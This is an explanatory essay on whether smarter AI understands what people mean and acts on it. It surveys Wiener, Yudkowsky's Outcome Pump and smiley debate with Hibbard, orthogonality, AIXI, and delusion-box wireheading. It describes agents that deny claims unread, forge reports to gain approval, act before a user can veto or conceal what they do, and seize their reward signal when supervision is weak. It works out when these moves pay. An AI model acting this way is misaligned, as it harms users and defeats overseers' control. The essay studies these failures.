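# Does greater intelligence bring understanding of what people mean and of what one's own actions do?

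## The three questions and the terms they need

Philosophers and computer scientists who study advanced artificial intelligence have argued for decades over whether a machine intelligent enough to endanger people would also be intelligent enough to understand them. Some worry that a powerful system would carry out an instruction to the letter and bring disaster on the person who gave it. Asked to rid the world of a disease, for example, it might kill the patients. Skeptics reply that a machine able to win arguments, evade safeguards and run laboratories could hardly fail to understand what the request meant. They argue that a machine that did fail to understand would not be much of a threat, and that the makers of one that understood could just tell it to do what they mean.

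This answer is partly right, but accepting all of it means answering three questions at once. Does the system understand what the person giving the instruction intended? Does it foresee what its actions will cause, for other people and for itself? And do its beliefs about these things guide its choice?

The three questions can have different answers even in ordinary cases. Suppose a woman asks a household agent (a program that can act on her accounts as well as answer her) to cut her monthly bills. The agent might not understand that she wants to keep the services she relies on. It might understand that but fail to foresee that cancelling her phone line will also disconnect her mother's fall alarm. Or it might get both of these right and cancel the line anyway, because it bases its choices on the size of the bill. The alarm stops working in all three cases. More intelligence would plausibly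 correct the first two failures, but most of the dispute is about whether it would correct the third.

Foresight also covers what happens to the system itself. An agent may or may not foresee that its owner will switch it off afterwards, or that taking control of its own reward signal (called wireheading) would leave its actual task undone.

### What an instruction leaves unsaid

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan start with a request for coffee. They write that a friend will pour a cup from the pot or buy one from a shop. The friend won't bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although nobody ruled these out. An AI agent might buy a coffee plantation or order a cup for delivery in three weeks, and in some sense it would have got coffee.

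The *intended meaning* of an instruction is what the person wants done, including the conditions they leave unsaid. In the coffee example, these are that the coffee be drinkable, arrive soon, cost a few dollars and not belong to somebody else. A *literal reading* is anything, wanted or not, that satisfies the words of the instruction or a formal score used in their place.

Schneier and Raghavan think longer instructions can't close the gap, because people don't think to rule out every unintended reading in advance. They illustrate this with a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

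People mostly understand each other anyway, because hearers infer much of what speakers leave unsaid. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), the philosopher Paul Grice's classic account of how they do this, separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates*, or conveys without saying. A man standing beside a stopped car remarks that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but his remark would be irrelevant unless he thought this at least possible, so the driver infers that he does. The inference rests on what Grice called the Cooperative Principle, the presumption that people fit their contributions to the accepted purpose of the exchange by being informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. A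 hearer combines that presumption with the words, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this available and know that they do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that what people convey indirectly through imperatives, such as requests, falls outside Grice's technical term, though it works in a similar way. Grice wanted his scheme to cover directing other people's actions too, and he found the same expectations where nobody is talking. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and a cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.

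Grice also held that what a speaker implicates can be indeterminate, because several suppositions may make equally good sense of the same remark. So the intended meaning can't always be spelled out as a longer, more exact sentence. The person who wants coffee may never have considered many of the situations that a resourceful agent could bring about.

More importantly, inferring what someone means leaves the listener with only a belief about it, not a desire to help. Grice recognized that a speaker can mislead by quietly breaking a conversational rule, and such a speaker deceives better the more exactly he knows what his listener will take for granted. A good friend wants you to have your coffee, but a con artist who doesn't care whether you get it can read implied meaning just as well.

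Behaviour alone often doesn't reveal this difference. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" that would measure the gap between what a reasonable person would take a user's request to mean and what the agent did. It leaves out plain errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures when the user wanted the third's. Their follow-up essay, *AIs as Modern Genies*, gives the example of an AI agent told to clear a backlog of insurance claims, which might simply deny them all. The coefficient would be useful to anyone buying such an agent, but it would not show whether the agent had misunderstood the job or had understood it and denied the claims anyway.

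### What predicts and what chooses

Telling those two agents apart requires terms for what goes on inside a system. A system's *world model* is the part that predicts what is true and what will follow from an action, including what people would say about it. Here, a system understands a person's intention if its world model can predict which results she would accept and which she would reject, even in cases she never mentioned. One can say that a system understands in this sense without taking a view on whether it is conscious.

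The *objective* is the criterion by which the system actually makes its choices, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it. This criterion may differ from the one the designers intended.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent then tries to make as large as possible. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each number by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

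EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The probabilities P come from the world model. The utilities U do not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, build on this division in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They appeal to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities by its own standards or behaves as though it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. They conclude that a capable mind both predicts and steers, and that only prediction has a single standard of success. Good forecasters will come to agree about tomorrow's sky because they are all predicting the same one, but skill will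 not bring generals on opposite sides of a war to agree on who should win it.

*Reward* is the numerical signal engineers use to train or steer a learning agent. It shapes the agent during training, while the objective is whatever selects the trained agent's actions. The two are easy to confuse, but they may differ.

Yudkowsky and Soares show how delicate the choice of reward can be, even for a task as well behaved as weather forecasting. If engineers reward a system in proportion to the number it assigned to the right answer, it learns to assign gigantic numbers to every answer. Suppose the engineers then require the numbers to sum to 100 percent, and one of two possible answers has an 80 percent chance of being true. A forecaster that honestly reports 80 and 20 earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while one that claims complete certainty in the likelier answer earns 0.8, so training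 now favours false certainty. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer fixes this. Honest reporting then earns the most on average, and a forecaster that gives zero probability to something that happens receives an unlimited penalty.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Predictions can be graded with a mathematical score that prevents this. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody has a comparably simple score for whether a system is trying to bring about the outcomes people want.

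### Two plans

The insurance agent must choose between two plans, and its score is the number of claims it clears in an hour. Plan A is to read each claim, which clears 10. Plan B is to deny every claim unread, which clears 90. The agent's world model also predicts how likely its user is to approve of each plan.

| Plan | Score | Predicted approval | Score × approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read each claim | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
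| B: deny every claim unread | 90 | 3% | 2.7 |

An agent that maximises the score picks B. It understands how its user will react, since it predicts with near certainty that the user will be appalled. More accurate predictions would not change its choice, because it does not use the approval figures to choose. If the approval figure for A rose to 99.9 percent and the one for B fell to 0.1 percent, the agent would still compare only the scores, 90 and 10.

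If approval is included in the score, for instance by multiplying the two, plan A scores 9.5 and plan B scores 2.7, so the agent reads the claims. The accuracy of its approval estimates now matters too. A cruder agent that estimated approval for B at 20 percent would value B at 18 and choose it. It would switch to A if its estimate for B fell below about 10.6 percent. Here greater intelligence has the effect the optimist expects, because someone has made the score depend on approval.

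How approval enters the score also matters. If designers instead add a bonus of *w* points times the predicted approval, plan A is worth 10 + 0.95*w* and plan B is worth 90 + 0.03*w*, so A wins only when *w* exceeds about 87. With a bonus of 50, the agent denies every claim even though its score includes approval. Approval is also only a stand-in for intention. A plan to deny everything and show the user a forged report might score 90 with 97 percent predicted approval, and it would beat both other plans when the score is multiplied by predicted approval. In a milder case of pleasing people without serving them, an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users and feed their anger, as Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *AI-Induced Psychosis*.

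Even an agent that cares only about its score has a reason to consider what the user thinks, because a user who is appalled will stop it. If she reviews each plan beforehand and vetoes whatever she dislikes, the expected score of B falls to 90 × 0.03 = 2.7, and A scores higher even without an approval term. But the need for her approval is then only an obstacle to the agent. If it acts before she looks, or conceals what it is doing, B is worth 90 again. Better foresight would help it find such opportunities.

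The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He found support in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he did not rest the thesis on it, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them.

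Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the same thesis in *Orthogonality* with an example about tiny titanium cubes. A person desperate for money could work out how to produce as many cubes as possible for a buyer. Another mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, without a buyer or any need for money. It might get top marks on a written ethics exam and still go on making cubes. In a 2024 note on his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky said his concern was what a superintelligence would want, and denied ever having argued that it would struggle to understand or predict human values.

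These arguments show that an AI can understand what people mean and what its own actions do and still not choose what people want, but they don't show how often this will happen. Bostrom presents his thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any way of training an AI makes some preferences easier to instil than others.

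### When the objective is itself learned

Somebody fixed the insurance agent's score without reference to anything the agent knew about people. Without that assumption, the optimist has an argument. Suppose the agent instead learns what counts as good claims work from the same texts, examples and corrections that teach it to predict people. Early on, it notices that people like speed, and it rates B at 90 and A at 10. Later it learns that clearing a claim means deciding it fairly, so it lowers its rating of B to 2 and picks A. Better understanding has changed its choice without anyone adding a term for approval.

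This design is plausible. Developers of large language models first train a network to predict human writing and then train the same network further to act as an assistant, so whatever selects its answers develops from what it has learned about people. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that real AI systems do not have cleanly separated modules for prediction and steering. The theorem they cite describes how an efficient agent behaves, but not whether its beliefs and goals came from a common source.

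Still, a common source does little to guarantee that the agent's objective will match what people intend. Training might fix the objective early, while the agent understands people poorly, and leave it unchanged as that understanding improves. The agent could then explain fair claims work in detail but would still choose by its old preference for speed. Or training might reward something that is only close to the intention, such as the approval of the people who rate the agent's answers, and the objective might settle on that. Much therefore depends on whether the objective keeps changing as understanding improves, and in which direction. This is partly an engineering question, and examples with two plans cannot answer it.

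People also use the word "intelligence" in several senses. Here it means skill at prediction and at reaching goals, whatever those goals are. This is close to what Bostrom means by the word, and to what Yudkowsky and Soares call prediction and steering.

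## 1960–2011: early warnings about instructions carried out literally

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against a reassuring belief of the time, that a machine can produce only what people put into it and so people will always stay in charge. His counterexample was a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

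Wiener then imagined a learning program of this kind deciding when to launch an attack in a push-button war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the program might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. In his more ordinary example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production months earlier.

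Wiener compared these machines to the magic in old stories, which he called "literal-minded". In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener concluded that anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

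Another of his stories, from the *Arabian Nights*, fits less well. A fisherman frees a genie who has vowed to kill him. The genie wants the fisherman dead and hasn't taken anything too literally. Wiener could list the two stories together because he thought the trouble came from incomplete communication between two parties foreign to each other, made worse by the machine's speed. He was not asking how much the machine understood. People might be able to stop the machine but not realize in time that they should.

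He also did not expect cleverer machines to be more obedient. He wrote that slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up controlling their Roman masters. By that analogy, a more intelligent machine might understand its owner better and obey him less.

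Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, assumed that machines would come to understand people. In his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), he predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step and instead convey what they wanted through gestures and examples, while "intention-understanding programs" wrote the code. He still thought it dangerous to let servants choose the means, because the more methods a servant can choose from, the more can go wrong. The master may find out too late that the servant has misinterpreted his goals, "perhaps even maliciously".

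Minsky mentioned both honest servants who misinterpret a goal and malicious ones, who understand it but have no reason to act on it. He did not say which he expected machines to resemble. He was clearer about programs that improve themselves, which he thought could come to put their own goals ahead of ours through the slightest accident of careless design. He also held that our goals are themselves ambiguous, though we like to think we know what we want and just can't express it. Better understanding would not remove this difficulty, since even a perfect reader of intentions might find nothing definite to read.

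### The Outcome Pump

In 2007, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* described an imaginary device that has no mind and so understands nothing. The device, called the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and flips a coin, he will see heads, because the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails.

The owner can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If the device resets 99 percent of the futures with heads and 1 percent of those with tails, the odds on a fair coin go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, if an outcome *o* has an ordinary probability P(*o*) and a reset probability *r*(*o*), the pump makes its final probability proportional to

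P(*o*) × (1 − *r*(*o*)).

The pump therefore selects futures only by how likely they already were and how low a chance of a reset its owner has given them.

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother inside. The reader has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, but it has scanners, so the reader holds up a photograph of their mother, has the device find her body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body into the air and away from the building at great speed.

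To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a firefighter carries her to a spot 30 metres from the centre, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that the gas main explodes and throws her 200 metres. The rescue is a thousand times more likely. But suppose the owner's settings keep one in a billion of the futures that leave her at 30 metres and one in 10,000 of those that leave her at 200. The rescue then has a weight of 10⁻² × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹ and the explosion 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹, so the explosion is a hundred times more likely than the rescue.

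The pump has a safeguard called the Regret Button, and it resets nearly every future in which the owner presses the button. In the story, a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for the button. Because he never presses it, the future in which he dies passes the test just as a happy one would. The user's veto in the insurance example had the same weakness, since it protected her only if she saw the plan in time.

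The obvious repair is to forbid explosions, so the owner makes a reset nearly certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume, but this time his mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then parodies a longer wish that also rules out making the walls crumble so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to carry out the body.

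Each of these conditions blocks the future it describes. The owner wrote each one after imagining a bad future and deciding that he hated it. But the device receives only his verdict, without the concern for his mother that produced it, so it has no way to evaluate a future he hasn't judged. To be safe this way, he would have to record a verdict on every possible future, which Yudkowsky compares to programming a chess computer by storing a move for every possible position.

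He thinks people underestimate the problem because terrible plans don't occur to them. He gives the example of some early biologists who expected natural selection for small populations to make animals restrain their own breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

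A complete wish would have to include everything the owner values that could affect how he judges the outcome. He wants his mother alive, unburned and not traumatised. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though he would rather keep the dog. If a wormhole dropped her on a desert island, that would be better than death but worse than having her at home with her family. He might hesitate if saving her meant the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. The original wish left out the values behind these judgments, and he can't know beforehand which ones he will need.

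Yudkowsky measures the length of the full wish by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all the judgments a person would make. He thinks this length is large, though it is finite because a brain is finite. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that already shared all its owner's standards would not need a wish at all.

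This argument is convincing about criteria that people write by hand for a device that can bring about almost anything. It matters less when the device has few options, as with a lift, which needs no morality to take its passengers to the right floor. Yudkowsky himself treats weak or stupid genies as a separate class.

A full description can also be long yet take little work to supply, just as a short note can give the address of a large library. If a machine had already learned how people judge outcomes, an instruction might only have to point to what it had learned. (Language models later led to a dispute over whether this refutes the essay.) The Outcome Pump has learned nothing, so its owner has to spell out everything in the wish.

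### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky had already been arguing about a machine that does learn. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, proposed giving intelligent machines unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into a more powerful machine as its source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing.

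On a mailing list in May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. He added that the machine would seem to work for as long as it could not replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

Hibbard replied the next day that intelligence is essentially a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of behaviour. An intelligent machine's model, he argued, would connect human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and a worthwhile job, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother begins with simple responses to touch, warmth and milk, and becomes richer as the baby learns about her. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that his model of the world never led him to think of replacing her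 with a doll and a tape recording.

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In the draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, a superintelligence that took its values from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the assumptions behind this contradictory, because they required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

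Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell real smiles from molecular smileys. In an email of 12 June 2006, he distinguished between noticing that two images differ and sorting them the way people want. Any computer can do the first by comparing pixels, but the pixels don't determine whether both images should count as smiles. Suppose an AI is trained on three smiles, marked positive, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked negative. It later encounters more smiles, along with galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smileys. A rule that accepts only the real smiles fits all the training examples, but so does a rule that also accepts the smileys.

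In *Magical Categories*, a fuller reply published in 2008, Yudkowsky showed how many rules can fit the same examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positive and negative. With only four pixels, there are 16 possible images and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them. If someone labels ten of those images, 2^6 = 64 ways of sorting still agree with every label. For any one of the other six images, half of these put it in the positive group and half in the negative. The learner's built-in preference for some rules over others decides how it sorts the unlabeled images.

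Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he warned might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it sorts another hundred without a mistake. The Pentagon then finds that it does no better than chance. The photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and those of forest from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In the 2006 email he pointed out that someone might have wanted a weather detector and been dismayed to get a tank detector. He thought a planet-sized network trained on the same photographs would have failed in the same way.

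Whether something counts as a smile also depends on why someone is asking. According to Yudkowsky, Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular smiley isn't a smile because he was thinking about what he wanted a machine to produce. A person sorting paintings might be just as sure that the Mona Lisa, who is only paint, is smiling.

A learner might still choose the right rule, since people also see a limited number of faces and agree that a smiley is not a person. In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky explained why nobody would correct the machine if it chose the wrong one. Early on, the AI can't make molecular smileys, so its training never tests whether they count as smiles. By the time it can make them, its designers' frowns matter very little against so many smileys. It has kept learning physics and engineering, but the classifier that serves as its objective hasn't changed since early training.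 The AI may know that people don't consider these things smiles, but it doesn't use that knowledge when it chooses what to do.

Hibbard had by then given up the hard-wired classifier. In a 2004 paper he had proposed a machine that would never stop learning to recognise people and their happiness, with human agreement as the reward for this learning. A second learning process would choose the machine's behaviour and be rewarded for the happiness that the first process recognised. Hibbard defended this design in an email of 15 June 2006. He wrote that people know what others mean because they largely agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

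This is a better argument than the charge of contradiction, because it gives the machine a reason to update its idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, since the machine would now have to recognise agreement and might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. He also argued in *Magical Categories* that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be no protection, because a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. That is a serious objection to rewarding smiles, but a weaker one to Hibbard's later target of long-term life satisfaction, because a person with a face fixed in a smile is not satisfied with life.

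### The ghost in the machine and "do what I mean"

Yudkowsky thought that people like Hibbard went wrong by imagining a program as instructions to somebody. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, from 2008, he retells stories from people who tutored programming students. One student had to write a program that adjusted a cookie recipe to the number of guests, and his first line told the computer to preheat the oven. Another wrote a program that printed its totals before calculating them. When his tutor pointed this out, he answered that the right solution was logical and the computer should put the lines in order.

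A human assistant would have done so. But no one inside the computer reads the program and sees what the student was trying to do, and Yudkowsky argued that the same is true of an AI. As he told Hibbard in 2006, "The AI *is* the code", though people picture a ghost in the machine that looks over its instructions and decides whether they make sense. Any part of the system that reviews the objective is also code, and it judges by whatever standard its programming or training gave it. An AI can still surpass its makers. The chess computer Deep Blue found moves that its programmers could never have chosen for it, and it did so by running their code.

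Programmers could write the reviewer themselves, as code that checks the AI's objective against what they intended. Yudkowsky discussed this idea in the long version of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), in passages that the AI researcher Richard Loosemore later quoted and attacked in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). Yudkowsky thought such a check would be an extremely good idea. But an instruction to "Do What I Mean" must also be written as code, and programmers can get it wrong. If the instruction is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, the AI might do best by rewiring their brains.

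The mistake in this example is easy to find. The AI can produce satisfaction directly, but it can't change what the programmers meant in the past. They could refer to those past intentions instead, but would then have to say what the AI should do where the intentions were vague or conflicting. This is Minsky's difficulty again, and they could make a mistake there too.

This argument is weaker than the one about smileys, however. It shows that programmers could miswrite the instruction, but not that they probably would or that every error would be disastrous. An AI with a roughly correct version might even report the remaining errors because its makers would want to know about them, whereas an AI that counts smiles would have no such reason.

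### An assumption about design

Yudkowsky's reply holds for the machine that Hibbard described in 2001. In that design, engineers train a classifier, freeze it and install it as the objective, so nothing the rest of the system learns can change it. The contradiction Hibbard alleged disappears, because the crude idea of a smile is in a different part of the machine from the great intelligence. Hibbard had accepted this division. In *Reply to AIRisk* he describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and says that Yudkowsky makes the same separation.

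He also argued in his defence that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a classifier that recognised human expressions better than people do. That may well be true for the faces, voices and gestures that people actually produce. But the classifier would also have to be right about everything a superintelligence could make to get a positive result from it, and its designers could not have collected examples of those things.

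Hibbard's comparison with a baby suggests a machine whose objective changes as it learns. Learning about her mother makes a child better at getting milk and also changes what she wants, until she cares whether her mother is happy. If an AI's objective developed this way, as it did for the insurance agent that learned what counts as good claims work, the reply about the frozen classifier would not apply. Hibbard said this would happen in any truly intelligent AI, but his evidence came from human beings, and in 2006 he acknowledged that the algorithms human brains use were still unknown.

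Yudkowsky had not shown the opposite either. His reply assumes that people would build advanced AI with its objective separate from its understanding. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated a similar assumption in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), where they assumed that a future AI would have a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs.

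The point about the ghost doesn't establish this separation, because a system can consist entirely of code and still revise its objective as it learns more about people. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that whatever determines those revisions might also go wrong, but it need not be as crude as a detector trained on a few smiling faces.

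## 2011–2022: theory of agents that can alter themselves and their reward

In 2011 nobody knew whether advanced AI would keep its objective separate from its understanding, but researchers who wanted to prove things about such AI usually assumed that it would. Their models give an agent a fixed rule for ranking futures and let it predict those futures as well as possible, so a lack of intelligence can't explain what goes wrong. The models also raise two questions that the stories about genies leave out: whether an agent can foresee its own destruction, and whether a clever enough agent would see that seizing its own reward is pointless.

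### AIXI and the anvil

The best-known of these models is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in detail in a 2005 book. Nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computing power, but theorists use it to study the consequences of near-perfect prediction and planning.

AIXI deals with the world in turns. On each turn it sends out an action and gets back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts and discards those that don't reproduce what it has seen so far. Each remaining program *q* gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The value of a plan π is then

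V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (total reward that *q* would return if AIXI followed π),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs. AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest value, looks at the new percept and calculates again.

This gives AIXI great foresight about everything except itself. Every program on its list takes in actions and returns percepts, so AIXI is outside the world that the program describes. No program on the list could contain a copy of AIXI, because no computer can carry out AIXI's calculations.

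Suppose that something close to AIXI runs on a computer in a workshop, under an anvil hanging from a rope, and controls a robot that can cut the rope. By dropping anvils on other things, it could learn exactly what they do to metal cabinets, and it would predict that the computer's cabinet will crumple too. But it can't represent that cabinet as the thing choosing its actions, so it would predict that it will go on choosing actions and receiving percepts after the anvil falls. It can't learn otherwise from experience, because dropping the anvil once would destroy it. Critics of the model call this the anvil problem. More computing power would not solve it, since AIXI is already defined as having unlimited computing power.

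Martin, Everitt and Hutter, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found that AIXI's hypotheses already include the possibility that its percepts will stop. Those hypotheses are programs, some of which run forever without returning another percept, and no general method can exclude them beforehand. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other, 0.2 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that AIXI dies on this turn, meaning that it sees and does nothing more.

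Martin and colleagues proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which every reward is zero. An agent can therefore weigh the risk of death without having an explicit concept of it. But whether it avoids death depends on the reward scale that its engineers happened to choose. Ten more turns at 0.3 each are worth 3 and death is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. If the engineers subtract 1 from every reward, the same ten turns are worth −7 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. In most models of reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change what the agent does. Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect as a tripwire, by building an agent that will destroy itself once it becomes capable enough to do so. They admit that such an agent would also be a hazard.

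These results are about an agent that knows the true probabilities from the start. AIXI has to learn them, and surviving leads it to underestimate the risk of death. Suppose it begins undecided between a safe world and one in which every turn carries a 10 percent risk of death. After surviving ten turns, it gives the dangerous world a probability of 26 percent, and after fifty turns half a percent, even if the dangerous world is the real one. Only its death could have raised that probability. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk it is running tends to zero however great the real risk is, although it can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, is deadly.

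This repairs part of the anvil problem. AIXI can now give some probability to its own end, and if rewards are positive, it will avoid an action that it expects to be fatal. It still can't work out from the physics of anvils that this one would be fatal. One program on its list describes the workshop and stops when the anvil lands, while another describes the same workshop and carries on returning percepts. Both fit everything AIXI has seen, so its prediction depends on which program is shorter. A person in the workshop would reason that she is made of the same sort of stuff as other things that anvils crush, but AIXI can't, because none of its hypotheses describe it as made of anything.

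The model also covers only the agent's complete end. If an anvil merely damaged the computer's memory, AIXI would still receive percepts but would choose badly, whereas its calculations assume that it will always choose well. Theorists can also interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next instead of death, an option that *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explores.

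### The delusion box

Wireheading takes its name from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a button. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep.

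A rat may be too stupid to know that the current isn't food. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines agents modelled on AIXI, to which this explanation doesn't apply. Each agent has a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent perceives the result. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can program it to show anything.

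Their reinforcement learner, which maximises the reward it perceives, programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, on every turn. It doesn't even have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be its probability that it does, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least P per turn. Honest work is worth at most P*r* + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that it would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

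P > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If honest work pays 0.6, it needs to be about 71 percent sure.

A second agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, but its utility function depends only on its observations, so it uses the box to show itself the observations that count as success. Each turn of delay halves the value of success. If actually reaching the goal takes ten turns and faking it takes two, the agent will use the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 2^(2−10), or about 0.4 percent. A third agent, which tries to predict its observations correctly, fills its view with something easy to predict.

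Only Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent leaves the delusion box alone most of the time. It is designed to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, and observations it generates itself through the box rule out very few. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That goes too far, because the agent behaves as its designers specified, but they specified only curiosity. It would have no reason to do useful tasks such as bookkeeping, or to spare people who got in the way of an informative experiment.

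### When seizing the signal pays

The delusion box takes no effort to use and works at once. In practice, an agent would probably need time to gain control of its reward, so whether it did so would depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, while seizing the reward signal takes five steps that earn nothing, after which every step earns 1. Over *H* steps, honest work earns 0.6*H* and seizing the signal earns *H* − 5, so seizing it earns more when *H* is greater than 12.5.

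| Steps the agent looks ahead | Honest work | Seizing the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 12 | 15 |
| 100 | 60 | 95 |

An agent that plans ten steps ahead does its job, and an observer might conclude that it cares about the job. If engineers extend its planning to twenty steps, it stops working and pursues its reward signal instead, which is called wireheading. Its objective is the same as before, so the longer foresight causes the change.

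Supervision raises the break-even point. If an attempt to seize the signal succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the owner otherwise catches the agent and it gets no more reward, the break-even point rises to 20 steps. If the chance of success is 60 percent or less, honest work brings more reward however far the agent looks ahead. But a more capable agent would succeed more often, so supervision that is good enough for one agent may not be good enough for its successor.

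An agent that alters its own reward foresees that the work will go undone. It valued the work only as a way of getting reward, so by its own standard it loses nothing. Optimists object that a really intelligent agent would see that the change is pointless, but it is pointless only given what the designers wanted from the reward.

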